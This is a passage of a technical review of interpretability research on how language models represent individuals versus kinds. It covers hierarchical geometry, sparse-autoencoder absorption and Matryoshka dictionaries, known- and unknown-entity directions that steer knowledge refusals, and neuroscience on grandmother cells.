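Sakata and colleagues write all of these relations with the inclusion sign. In the location data, even the higher levels, such as Egypt and Africa, are individuals, so those data contain no step from an individual to a kind.

For each domain and level, they approximated the model's own processing with a linear map. With *s* for the state at the last token of a name in one layer, the map estimates the state for its parent category in a later layer:

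$$R(s) = W s + b.$$

They calculated *W* and *b* from eight examples. Running the map backwards from a category such as "soccer player" gives a direction that names of soccer players should share. The researchers classified a new name by choosing the category whose direction had the largest product with the name's state. To intervene, they subtracted the direction for the right category, added the direction for another, and checked whether the model now ranked the new category higher. This changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but its answer for LeBron James stayed basketball player when they tried to change it to tennis player.

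Accuracy is higher for persons and organizations than for organisms. This might be because membership is easier to recover than inclusion, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The data for this model include 202 persons in 33 categories and 389 organisms in 48, so a guess is more likely to be right for persons. "Soccer player" is also a more common phrase than "Carnivora".

The scores average over the levels of each hierarchy. The score for persons therefore combines membership (Messi is a soccer player) with inclusion (soccer players are athletes). Sakata and colleagues also plot the scores by level, but they analyse depth and don't discuss whether the lowest step is a different relation from the steps above it. A useful comparison would change only the relation and hold the domain, the number of options and the frequency of the names constant.

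Their main result is that hierarchies have a similar shape in different domains. The distance between the shapes formed by the category directions averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text. The points in these shapes are the directions for parent categories. In the domain of persons, these are kinds such as "soccer player" and "athlete", and Messi himself is not one of the points. The result therefore shows that kinds of people are arranged like kinds of organisms, but not whether individuals fit into a hierarchy the way the narrowest kinds do.

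The linear maps also don't reveal one general operation for membership. Maps trained in one domain could often classify names in another, but intervening with them worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the related idea that one concept falls under another if it has the other's attributes. An individual would then have more attributes than its kind. The method recovered WordNet's hierarchy with F1 scores of up to 0.77 (for animals in a Llama model). It also found suitable wider categories for pairs of concepts, such as "predator" for "dog" and "wolf", but these results again concern relations between kinds.

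### The geometry follows from which words occur together

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simple explanation of why models have this geometry. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur near each other in text, so vectors that reflect co-occurrence also reflect the hierarchy.

They measured co-occurrence in Wikipedia. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the probabilities of the single words. Their measure is

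$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and can't exceed 2. If *d* is the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, the average value is roughly

$$M(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}.$$

This gives 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for two words with the same parent, and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

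Nava and Wyart prove that vectors built from such numbers separate the broad branches of a regular hierarchy first and narrower ones later. In their example, one of the main directions of variation separates plants from animals, and later directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The proof relies on symmetry. A word outside the animal branch is equally far from matching positions among the birds and the fish, so it has no effect on the direction that separates them.

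They found the same order in vectors made from Wikipedia's statistics and in Gemma 2B's word vectors, using many small hierarchies of 15 words each. Vectors built from the fitted formula alone also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found. A model can therefore acquire this geometry without any mechanism designed for hierarchies, although it may still use the geometry.

The lowest items in their examples are kinds, such as "daisy" and "poppy". WordNet uses a separate type of link to connect individuals to their kinds, so a hierarchy built from its ordinary links would normally leave individuals out.

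Still, the formula makes a prediction that one can compare with the earlier results on names. In the idealised theory, all the vectors have the same length, so dividing by *M*(0) turns the values into cosine similarities:

| Pair | Predicted from the formula for kinds | Measured by Gupta and colleagues for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| An item and its parent category | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Two items in the same category | 0.08 | 0.22 |

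According to the formula, "daisy" should be closer to "flower" than to "poppy", but a name is closer to another name of the same kind than to the word for that kind. This is some evidence that an individual is not represented as just one more step down the same hierarchy.

It is not strong evidence, because the two studies used different texts and different methods of making vectors, and the prediction describes averages over a very regular hierarchy. The way people use names could also explain the reversal. A direct test would measure both rows for individuals and for kinds of similar frequency in the same set of vectors.

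### Larger dictionaries and rarer subjects

Park and colleagues point out that, in their geometry, an SAE may have trouble separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird" if the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the "animal" vector, because all three directions are then similar. They suggest it would be cleaner to represent "animal" once and add only the difference for each narrower category. Ordinary SAEs aren't required to do this, so how they divide a subject depends on their size and the data.

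Templeton and colleagues found in their three SAEs that general features tend to divide as the dictionary grows, a pattern called feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

The San Francisco feature splits even though San Francisco is an individual, with no instances or subkinds. The narrower features presumably represent places in the city or topics connected with it. Splitting therefore shows that a larger dictionary makes finer distinctions, but not whether these are between kinds, between parts of a thing or between subjects that people discuss in connection with it. This gives no reason to read the splits as a hierarchy of kinds with individuals at the bottom, or to think that splitting stops at individuals.

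Even the largest dictionary lacks features for many things the model has information about. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A missing feature therefore doesn't mean that the model fails to represent the borough.

Whether something gets its own feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training data. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A subject had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features in the dictionary. The 34-million-feature dictionary had only about 12 million working features, because the rest were never active.

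A subject that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary but not in the 1-million-feature one. A subject that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

This experiment covered both individuals (cities) and kinds (elements, animals and foods), and the threshold was similar for all four groups. So individuals are not special in having their own features, or in having features that appear only in larger dictionaries. The experiment tested only subjects whose name is a single, unambiguous word, so it doesn't show whether longer names like "Golden Gate Bridge" follow the same rule.

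### Why a bridge feature may ignore the Golden Gate Bridge

SAEs have a more serious problem with hierarchies, because a general feature can fail to respond to some of the things it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption and studied it in features for a word's first letter. For example, a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with S did not respond to "short", because a separate feature for that word encoded its first letter instead.

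The cause is the penalty that SAEs use to keep the number of active features low. To see how it works, suppose that a model represents "bridge" and the Golden Gate Bridge by two directions, *b* and *g*, which have length 1 and are at right angles. In 4 percent of the data, only *b* is present, because the text is about some other bridge. In another 1 percent, the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and both are present. The SAE has two ways to reconstruct these states perfectly:

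| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | *b* and *g* | *b* and *b* + *g* |
| Active for another bridge | *b* | *b* |
| Active for the Golden Gate Bridge | *b* and *g* | *b* + *g* only |
| Penalty for another bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for the Golden Gate Bridge | 2 | √2, or about 1.414 |

The penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction, which is √2 for *b* + *g*, so the average penalties are

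$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.060 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1.414 \approx 0.054.$$

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the bridge feature does not activate on the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAE's encoder can produce this behaviour exactly by detecting the bridge feature with the vector *b* − *g*, which gives 1 for another bridge and 1 − 1 = 0 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Detecting the merged feature with *g* gives 0 for another bridge and 1 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Some SAEs limit the number of active features directly, and their training similarly favours the merged solution because it represents the Golden Gate Bridge with one feature instead of two.

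By construction, the model in this example always represents the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge. Someone who studied only the SAE would see a bridge feature that responds to other bridges but not to this one, and might conclude that the model doesn't treat the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge.

The calculation would be the same if *g* stood for suspension bridges. Absorption can happen whenever one thing is present only if another is, whether the first is an individual or a kind. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested on a language model, and changing the dictionary's size or the strength of the penalty did not eliminate it.

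Templeton and colleagues found general features active alongside the specific one in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", so there is little sign of complete absorption there. A fully merged feature would also have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the direction for bridges, but no bridge feature appears among the named neighbours. This evidence comes from a single phrase and a selected list of neighbours, and a feature could still absorb part of a general direction.

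### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are one attempt to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A large dictionary contains several smaller ones, and training requires each of these to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the smaller dictionaries have sizes *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, the reconstruction error becomes a sum:

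$$\sum_{k} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_k} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the bridge feature but not for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. If the bridge feature is inactive on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the dictionary misses both *b* and *g*, and the squared error is 2. If the feature is active, only *g* is missing and the error is 1. Since such text makes up 1 percent of the data, leaving the feature inactive adds 0.01 to the average error but reduces the penalty by only about 0.006. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss unless the penalty has a large weight.

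Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, had less absorption than ordinary SAEs and that their features worked better for detecting or removing particular concepts. Their reconstructions were slightly worse. However, the standard absorption test uses the first letters of words, so doing well on it does not directly show that an SAE represents kinds and their individual members correctly.

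Nesting also has a cost of its own. A dictionary with too little room tends to mix related things, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In the example above, the smallest dictionary can reduce its error by tilting the bridge feature towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The best single direction is the main eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

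where the entries are the average products of the amounts of *b* and *g*. This direction is proportional to *b* + 0.24*g*, about 13 degrees away from *b*, and it lowers the average error from 0.010 to 0.008. The supposedly general feature now contains some of the kind's most famous member. A researcher might take this as evidence that the model represents bridges by a typical example, when the dictionary was simply too small.

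Tree-structured SAEs go further and build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a set of more specific features to each general one. A specific feature can be active only if its general feature is, which prevents absorption, where the general feature is inactive while the specific one is active. They report better reconstruction and more interpretable features than with an ordinary SAE.

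A tree, though, assumes much of what one would want to find out about individuals and kinds. It uses the same link for every step, so the step from "bridge" to "suspension bridge" looks the same as the step from "suspension bridge" to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also gives each feature only one parent, although the Golden Gate Bridge belongs under several headings, including suspension bridges and tourist attractions. The SAE could just as well place the bridge under San Francisco, because a San Francisco feature may be active almost whenever the bridge feature is. Features that are active together may stand for a member and its kind, a part and its whole, or a thing and its location.

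### Separating the model from the method

These problems limit what one can conclude from differences between individuals. Suppose that a bridge feature is active for a little-known footbridge but inactive for the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAE would produce this pattern by itself, because the Golden Gate Bridge is common enough to get its own feature, which can then absorb the general one, while the footbridge is too rare to get its own. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model represents famous things as individuals and obscure ones only as members of a kind.

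A probe can help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train it to detect bridges from the model's activations, leaving the Golden Gate Bridge out of the training data, and then apply it to text about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the probe succeeds where the SAE's bridge feature doesn't activate, the model still represents the information about the kind, and the feature fails to activate because of the SAE's dictionary. The researcher should then repeat the test with a narrower kind, such as cantilever bridges, that is about as common in the data as the Golden Gate Bridge. If absorption is equally frequent in both cases, it is not specific to individuals.

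Absorption can also create false evidence that an individual is the narrowest kind. The merged direction *b* + *g* looks like a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge as "bridge" plus extra detail, but the SAE would merge any two directions that appear together in this way, even if the model kept them separate. To find out how the model combines them, researchers have to change *b* and *g* separately in its activations and check whether its answers about the individual and the kind also change separately.

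## 2024 to 2026: directions for known and unknown entities

Some features represent what a text is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or bridges in general, while others represent whether the model can recall anything about an entity the text has just named. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found two features of the second kind in Gemma 2 2B. One is active on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and the film title "12 Angry Men". The other is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the city name "Anthon". The first feature's direction is a known-entity direction, and the second's is an unknown-entity direction.

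A basketball player, a city and a film have little in common except that each is an individual with a name. A feature that responds to all three might therefore be how a model represents that something is an individual. Testing this requires checking what else activates the feature and what the feature does.

### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 models complete statements about each one's attributes, such as a player's birthplace, a film's director or a city's country. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped entities with exactly one right answer.

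The labels are rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, and it can fail on the tested attributes while having information about others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests 2,150 facts both by asking questions and by giving the model a context like the one in which it probably saw each fact during training. It finds that models often encode facts they can't recall when asked. An "unknown" label therefore shows only that the model didn't recall the facts.

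### The separation score

For every name, Ferrando and colleagues recorded which SAE features were active at the name's last token. They then gave each feature a separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = \frac{\text{known names on which it is active}}{\text{all known names}} - \frac{\text{unknown names on which it is active}}{\text{all unknown names}}.$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active on every known name and no unknown one, and 0 if it is active equally often on both. For unknown-entity features, the share of known names is subtracted from the share of unknown names.

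A high score on players alone could belong to a feature for famous athletes. To find features that work for every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each type and kept the lowest of the four. With invented numbers for two features:

| Type | Feature A: known, unknown | Score of A | Feature B: known, unknown | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 90%, 5% | 0.85 | 70%, 20% | 0.50 |
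| Films | 80%, 10% | 0.70 | 65%, 20% | 0.45 |
| Cities | 40%, 30% | 0.10 | 60%, 20% | 0.40 |
| Songs | 75%, 15% | 0.60 | 65%, 10% | 0.55 |
| Lowest score | | 0.10 | | 0.40 |

Feature A has the better average, 0.56 against 0.48, but it hardly separates known cities from unknown ones. Feature B wins because its lowest score is higher. The known-entity feature is the one with the highest minimum among all features in all layers:

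$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_{\text{features}} \; \min_{\text{types}} \; s^{\text{known}}.$$

Before choosing features, Ferrando and colleagues also discarded any that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens from a large text collection. This removed features that are active most of the time.

### Why the middle layers

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores of the best features rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best minimum score in each layer also rises towards the middle, so the features there are more accurate and less tied to one type of entity. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

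This fits what other studies found about factual recall, in which the early layers gather a name's tokens at its last position and add attributes there. In "Wilson Brown", the name of an invented player, the token "Brown" is familiar and only its combination with "Wilson" is new, so nothing at the first layer can indicate that the model has no information about him. The early clues probably differ between types of entity. An odd spelling may suggest that a city is obscure, but an obscure song can have a title made of ordinary words. After the early layers have looked up a name, success or failure can look much the same for a song as for a city.

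That explanation is inferred from two sets of results, and Ferrando and colleagues didn't test it, for example by switching off early layers. The exact layer may also depend on the method. An informal forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, studies the same model with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what an MLP computes. It reports that features shared by three famous people appear throughout the network, mostly between layers 4 and 10.

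### Making a model refuse

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. They then used these directions to steer the chat version, which Google had trained further to answer users and to decline when it lacks the information. They call declining for this reason a knowledge refusal, as opposed to a safety refusal.

The test used 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the 2B chat model refused some of them. When the researchers raised the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, the model refused almost all of them, for all four entity types. With the same steering, it also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it clearly changed some individual answers. For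 example, the model normally refuses a question about Wilson Brown, but it invents an answer with that direction raised.

These are very strong interventions. The added vector was about twice as long as the state of the residual stream itself. If the two are at right angles, the steered state has a cosine similarity with the added direction *d* of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.89,$$

so the direction swamps nearly everything else at that position. The output is correspondingly erratic. Asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it said it had no access to such information, at 400 it couldn't find a player of that name, and at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. Since a push of this size could upset a model in any direction, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength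 for comparison.

A second intervention doesn't have this problem, because it adds nothing. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. For a vector *v* that a component would have written, and with *d* scaled to length 1, the change amounts to

$$v \leftarrow v - (v \cdot d)\,d.$$

The 2B model then refused far less often, which is the best evidence that ordinary refusals depend on the direction.

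The results in larger models are similar but weaker. Ferrando and colleagues describe the effects in Gemma 2 9B as less pronounced. Llama 3.1 8B already refuses most questions about unknown entities, so they also tested that model on questions about known entities. Raising its unknown-entity direction produced more refusals, and removing the direction produced fewer, but raising the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals.

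### Attention to the name

The directions also affect the later attention heads that retrieve attributes from a name. One such head in Gemma 2 2B promotes "NBA" and "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, "German" for the German town of Detmold, and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". Such heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

Steering changes this. Raising the known-entity direction at the end of an unknown name increases the attention that later heads pay to it, and raising the unknown-entity direction on a known name reduces it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random features, using 100 prompts, and counted the comparisons in which the direction had a significantly larger effect:

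| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-entity feature with the second-highest separation score did much better (9 of 10) than the one with the highest. So the feature with the highest separation score doesn't always have the largest effect.

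Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the directions work through the keys, the vectors that a head compares with its query to decide where to attend. Leaving out rescaling, a head with query *q* and key matrix *W* gives a name with state *x* the score *q* · *Wx*. Adding α*d* to the state changes the score to

$$q \cdot W(x + \alpha d) = q \cdot Wx + \alpha\,(q \cdot Wd).$$

Because the last term doesn't contain *x*, the direction raises or lowers attention by the same amount for a given query, whether the name is Kawhi Leonard or Detmold. It affects how much the head retrieves, but the content retrieved depends on the rest of the state.

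### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) uses attribution graphs to describe a related mechanism. These graphs estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, it continues with "Pickleball".

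The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, also promote the "can't answer" group. When the name is Michael Jordan, features related to him activate known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibit that group.

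As a simplified picture with invented numbers, let *k* be the total activity of the known-entity features and let the default be 1:

$$\text{refusal} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - k).$$

Batkin has *k* = 0, which leaves refusal at 1. Jordan has *k* = 3, which reduces refusal to 0. A name with *k* = 1.2 is recognised much less strongly than Jordan's, but its refusal is also 0.

Something like this last case seems to happen with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Anthropic's researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the features were inactive and the model refused without any intervention.

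Raising the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Contrary to expectations, raising the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most effects required intervention strengths well above those that occur naturally. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

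It is also unclear how common refusal by default is. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models, comparing the score of the top token that would begin an answer with the score of the top token that would begin an abstention. Components in earlier layers favoured answering. Those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak, so the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. These questions had no definite answer or lacked information, rather than involving unfamiliar names, so the result doesn't contradict the one for Claude. But it suggests that we shouldn't assume other models share Claude's default.

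The forum post on Gemma 2 2B sometimes conflicts with the findings of both Anthropic and Ferrando and colleagues, but its evidence is thin. It reports 106 features that are active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein and inactive for invented people. Removing all of them reduced the model's confidence in "basketball" for Jordan by only 1.8 percent, while removing 535 random features reduced it by 7.0 percent. The author concludes that the shared features aren't specific to recognising entities. The comparison is unfair because it removes five times as many random features. Per feature, removing the shared ones reduced confidence slightly more, by 0.017 percent against 0.013 percent.

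### Knowledge, familiarity or frequency

The term "known-entity direction" suggests that the direction represents whether the model can recall facts about an entity. The evidence has to rule out that it instead represents whether the model recognizes the name or how often the name appears in the training data, because the three usually go together.

The labels used by Ferrando and colleagues do depend on recalled facts, but dropping entities with exactly one right answer removed many of the cases in which a name is familiar but the model has little knowledge of the entity. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the approach to make models forget things, uses artificially generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as its unknown set. These names are both unfamiliar and unknown, so they can't be used to separate familiarity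 from knowledge either.

The same problem affects a check on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76 and 13 percent. The features clearly respond to novelty to some extent, but the models lack both familiarity with these songs and knowledge of them, so the check cannot separate the two.

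Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features merely track how predictable a token is, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael". They found correlations close to zero between the features' activations and the probability of the token, including 0.067 for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. But a feature that is rarely active can't have a high correlation with anything that varies on every token. If one treats the feature as simply on or off, and it is on for a share *f* of tokens, the correlation is

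$$r = \frac{m_{\text{on}} - m_{\text{off}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{f(1 - f)},$$

where the *m* are the average token probabilities when it is on and off, and σ is the standard deviation. The feature is on for 0.6 percent of tokens, so the square root is about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then means that tokens with the feature on are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. The result for the unknown-entity feature is more reassuring, since its correlation was zero to three decimal places. Predictability may thus explain part of what the known-entity feature responds to, though hardly all of it.

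Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models. Brzezinka used linear probes rather than SAE features, and trained them on the models' states at the end of questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, with 42 names in each group. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the probability that a randomly chosen famous name ranks above a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns count the famous athletes for whom all five of a model's answers were correct.

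| Model size | Probe, famous against invented | Correct, strict judge | Correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but gets most of its answers wrong. Probes also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with scores of 0.998 or higher, so the signal isn't just a reaction to strange spellings. They separated obscure names from invented ones less well, with scores of 0.82 to 0.91, which puts a rough limit on how much the form of an invented name contributes to the signal.

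Among famous athletes, nothing reliably distinguished those the model would be right about from those it would be wrong about. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but that result rests on only nine cases where the model was wrong, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive. The models also hardly ever acted on the signal, refusing twice in 2,520 answers.

This is good evidence that a model can register a name as familiar without being able to answer questions about the person accurately. It isn't evidence that a model can do so without knowing anything about the person, since even the smallest model answers at least three of five questions correctly for 19 of the 42 athletes under the lenient judge. Famous and invented names are also easy to tell apart, and results might differ for names of intermediate fame.

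The difference between recognising an entity and knowing a particular fact about it is clearest for famous things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a famous bridge whose name appears thousands of times in text, but whose opening year appears in only a small fraction of those mentions. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1 percent of questions about capitals. A model could therefore recognise the Golden Gate Bridge but fail to give its opening year, 1937, and an active known-entity direction wouldn't indicate that failure.

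Other directions may carry information about particular facts. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) argues that an unknown entity is comparatively easy to detect because its name is a combination of tokens the model hasn't seen, whereas a forgotten fact about a familiar entity involves the relation between the entity and the fact. It reports linear directions for whether a model can recall a given fact. Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate feature, at a token after the question, that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

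On balance, "recognised" describes the known-entity direction better than "known". Ferrando and colleagues write in their paper that the results suggest models might have a form of self-knowledge. The conference abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* uses "shows" instead of "suggests", but the more cautious wording is right. Frequency could also explain the directions, since no one in these studies compared names that are equally frequent but differ in how much information the text gives about them. Names from long lists of race results would be useful for this comparison, because they can occur often with almost no facts attached.

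### Do the directions respond to kinds?

If the known-entity direction marked whether something is an individual, it should be active on "Golden Gate Bridge" and inactive on "cantilever bridge", no matter how much the model can recall about cantilever bridges. Ferrando and colleagues chose their features using players, films, cities and songs, without a comparison set of kinds. Songs are also a less clear example of individuals, since one song can have many recordings and performances.

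Common nouns make up far more than 2 percent of English text, so the filter for frequently active features would have discarded any feature that was active on every familiar noun, whatever its separation score. The known-entity feature that remained is active on about one token in 170. It can't respond to all familiar kinds, but this is partly because the researchers excluded any feature that did. The filter also doesn't exclude a feature that responds to both familiar names and less common technical terms, such as "cantilever bridge" or "tungsten".

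The filter doesn't help with the unknown-entity direction. Invented kinds almost never occur in ordinary text, so a feature could be active on every one of them and still pass. One might expect a feature that detects failed lookups to be active on invented kinds, since the model has as little to retrieve for "glibberthorn" as for "Wilson Brown".

An appendix to the paper illustrates the two features with 40 sentences written by a language model. Most of the invented subjects are individuals, such as King Zephyrion and the Myroskian Sea, but a Quixium alloy, a Glibberthorn plant and a Vexnor device are kinds. However, all three words are capitalised like names, and the appendix has no familiar alloys or plants to compare them with. Ferrando and colleagues reasonably present the sentences as a sign that the features are very general, but a few examples can't show whether the features treat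 kinds differently from individuals.

There is some indirect evidence that these directions might not be limited to individual entities. Anthropic's researchers suppose that features for familiar entities or topics suppress the model's default refusal, and a topic can be a kind. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models respond to questions about nonexistent concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones, and it covers specialised terms in fields such as medicine and law as well as names. But it studies answers, not internal states, so the similarity could have another cause.

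A simple experiment would compare familiar individuals, invented individuals, familiar kinds and invented kinds, matched for length and frequency, with some of the kinds capitalised and some not. If the known-entity feature is active on "cantilever bridge" as often as on equally familiar names, it marks recognised subjects in general. If it is active on "Tylenol" but not on "cantilever bridge", it probably responds to the form of a name.

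### Recognising a name without identifying its bearer

The directions do not represent any particular individual, even if they turn out to respond only to individuals. Michael Jordan, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine" all activate the same feature. Many things share the property of being recognised, so a representation of it is general, like a representation of being a bridge. Unlike being a bridge, being recognised depends on the model as well as the thing, so Anthon is an unknown city only because of what a given model can recall about it.

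The amount of information involved makes the same point. A feature that is either on or off can convey at most one bit. To pick out one entity from the roughly 35,000 in the study takes

$$\log_2 35{,}000 \approx 15.1 \text{ bits}.$$

The known-entity direction might well separate the Golden Gate Bridge from an exact replica with an unfamiliar name, because the model would recognise only one of the names. The model would recognise the Brooklyn Bridge's name too, so the direction would not separate it from the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the two bridges look different.

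Two interventions on prompts about Michael Batkin show the difference between general features that lead a model to answer and features that influence which answer it gives. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened general known-answer features, Claude named an arbitrary sport. In the forum post's experiment on Gemma, adding the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, at twice their usual strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 percent and made it the top answer. Those features presumably include some for basketball itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate a representation of Jordan.

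In Anthropic's account, the features related to Jordan activate the known-entity features. The information that identifies the individual must therefore already be present when the known-entity features activate. That information could be spread over many features or, as *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) proposes, concentrated in neurons specific to one entity.

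## 2026: the search for neurons that stand for one entity

The idea that a single cell might stand for a single person began as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, long before language models. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a fictional surgeon who treats a man's troubled relationship with his mother by removing the brain cells that encode her. After the operation, the patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own (Barwich 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*). The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells", which gave the hypothesis its name.

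In this story, an individual and a kind depend on different cells. Barwich notes that later authors often used "grandmother cell" without separating a cell that responds only to *my* grandmother from one that responds to any grandmother. At about the same time as Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, which, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, code for categories of objects. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a stricter definition by Bowers, in which each neuron stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. Even this definition doesn't specify whether the thing is an individual or a kind.

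### Cells for Halle Berry and cells for spiders

The best-known evidence comes from eight patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began, and Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues used them to record from individual cells while the patients looked at pictures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), they report on 993 units, each either one neuron or a few whose signals can't be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject.

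One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to images of Catwoman that showed someone else. The Catwoman comparison resembles the replica test for the Golden Gate Bridge, because both compare things that look alike but are not the same individual.

Another unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and to the words "Sydney Opera" but not "Eiffel Tower". The patient believed that all the pictures showed the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's activity matched what the patient thought the building was, even when the patient was wrong.

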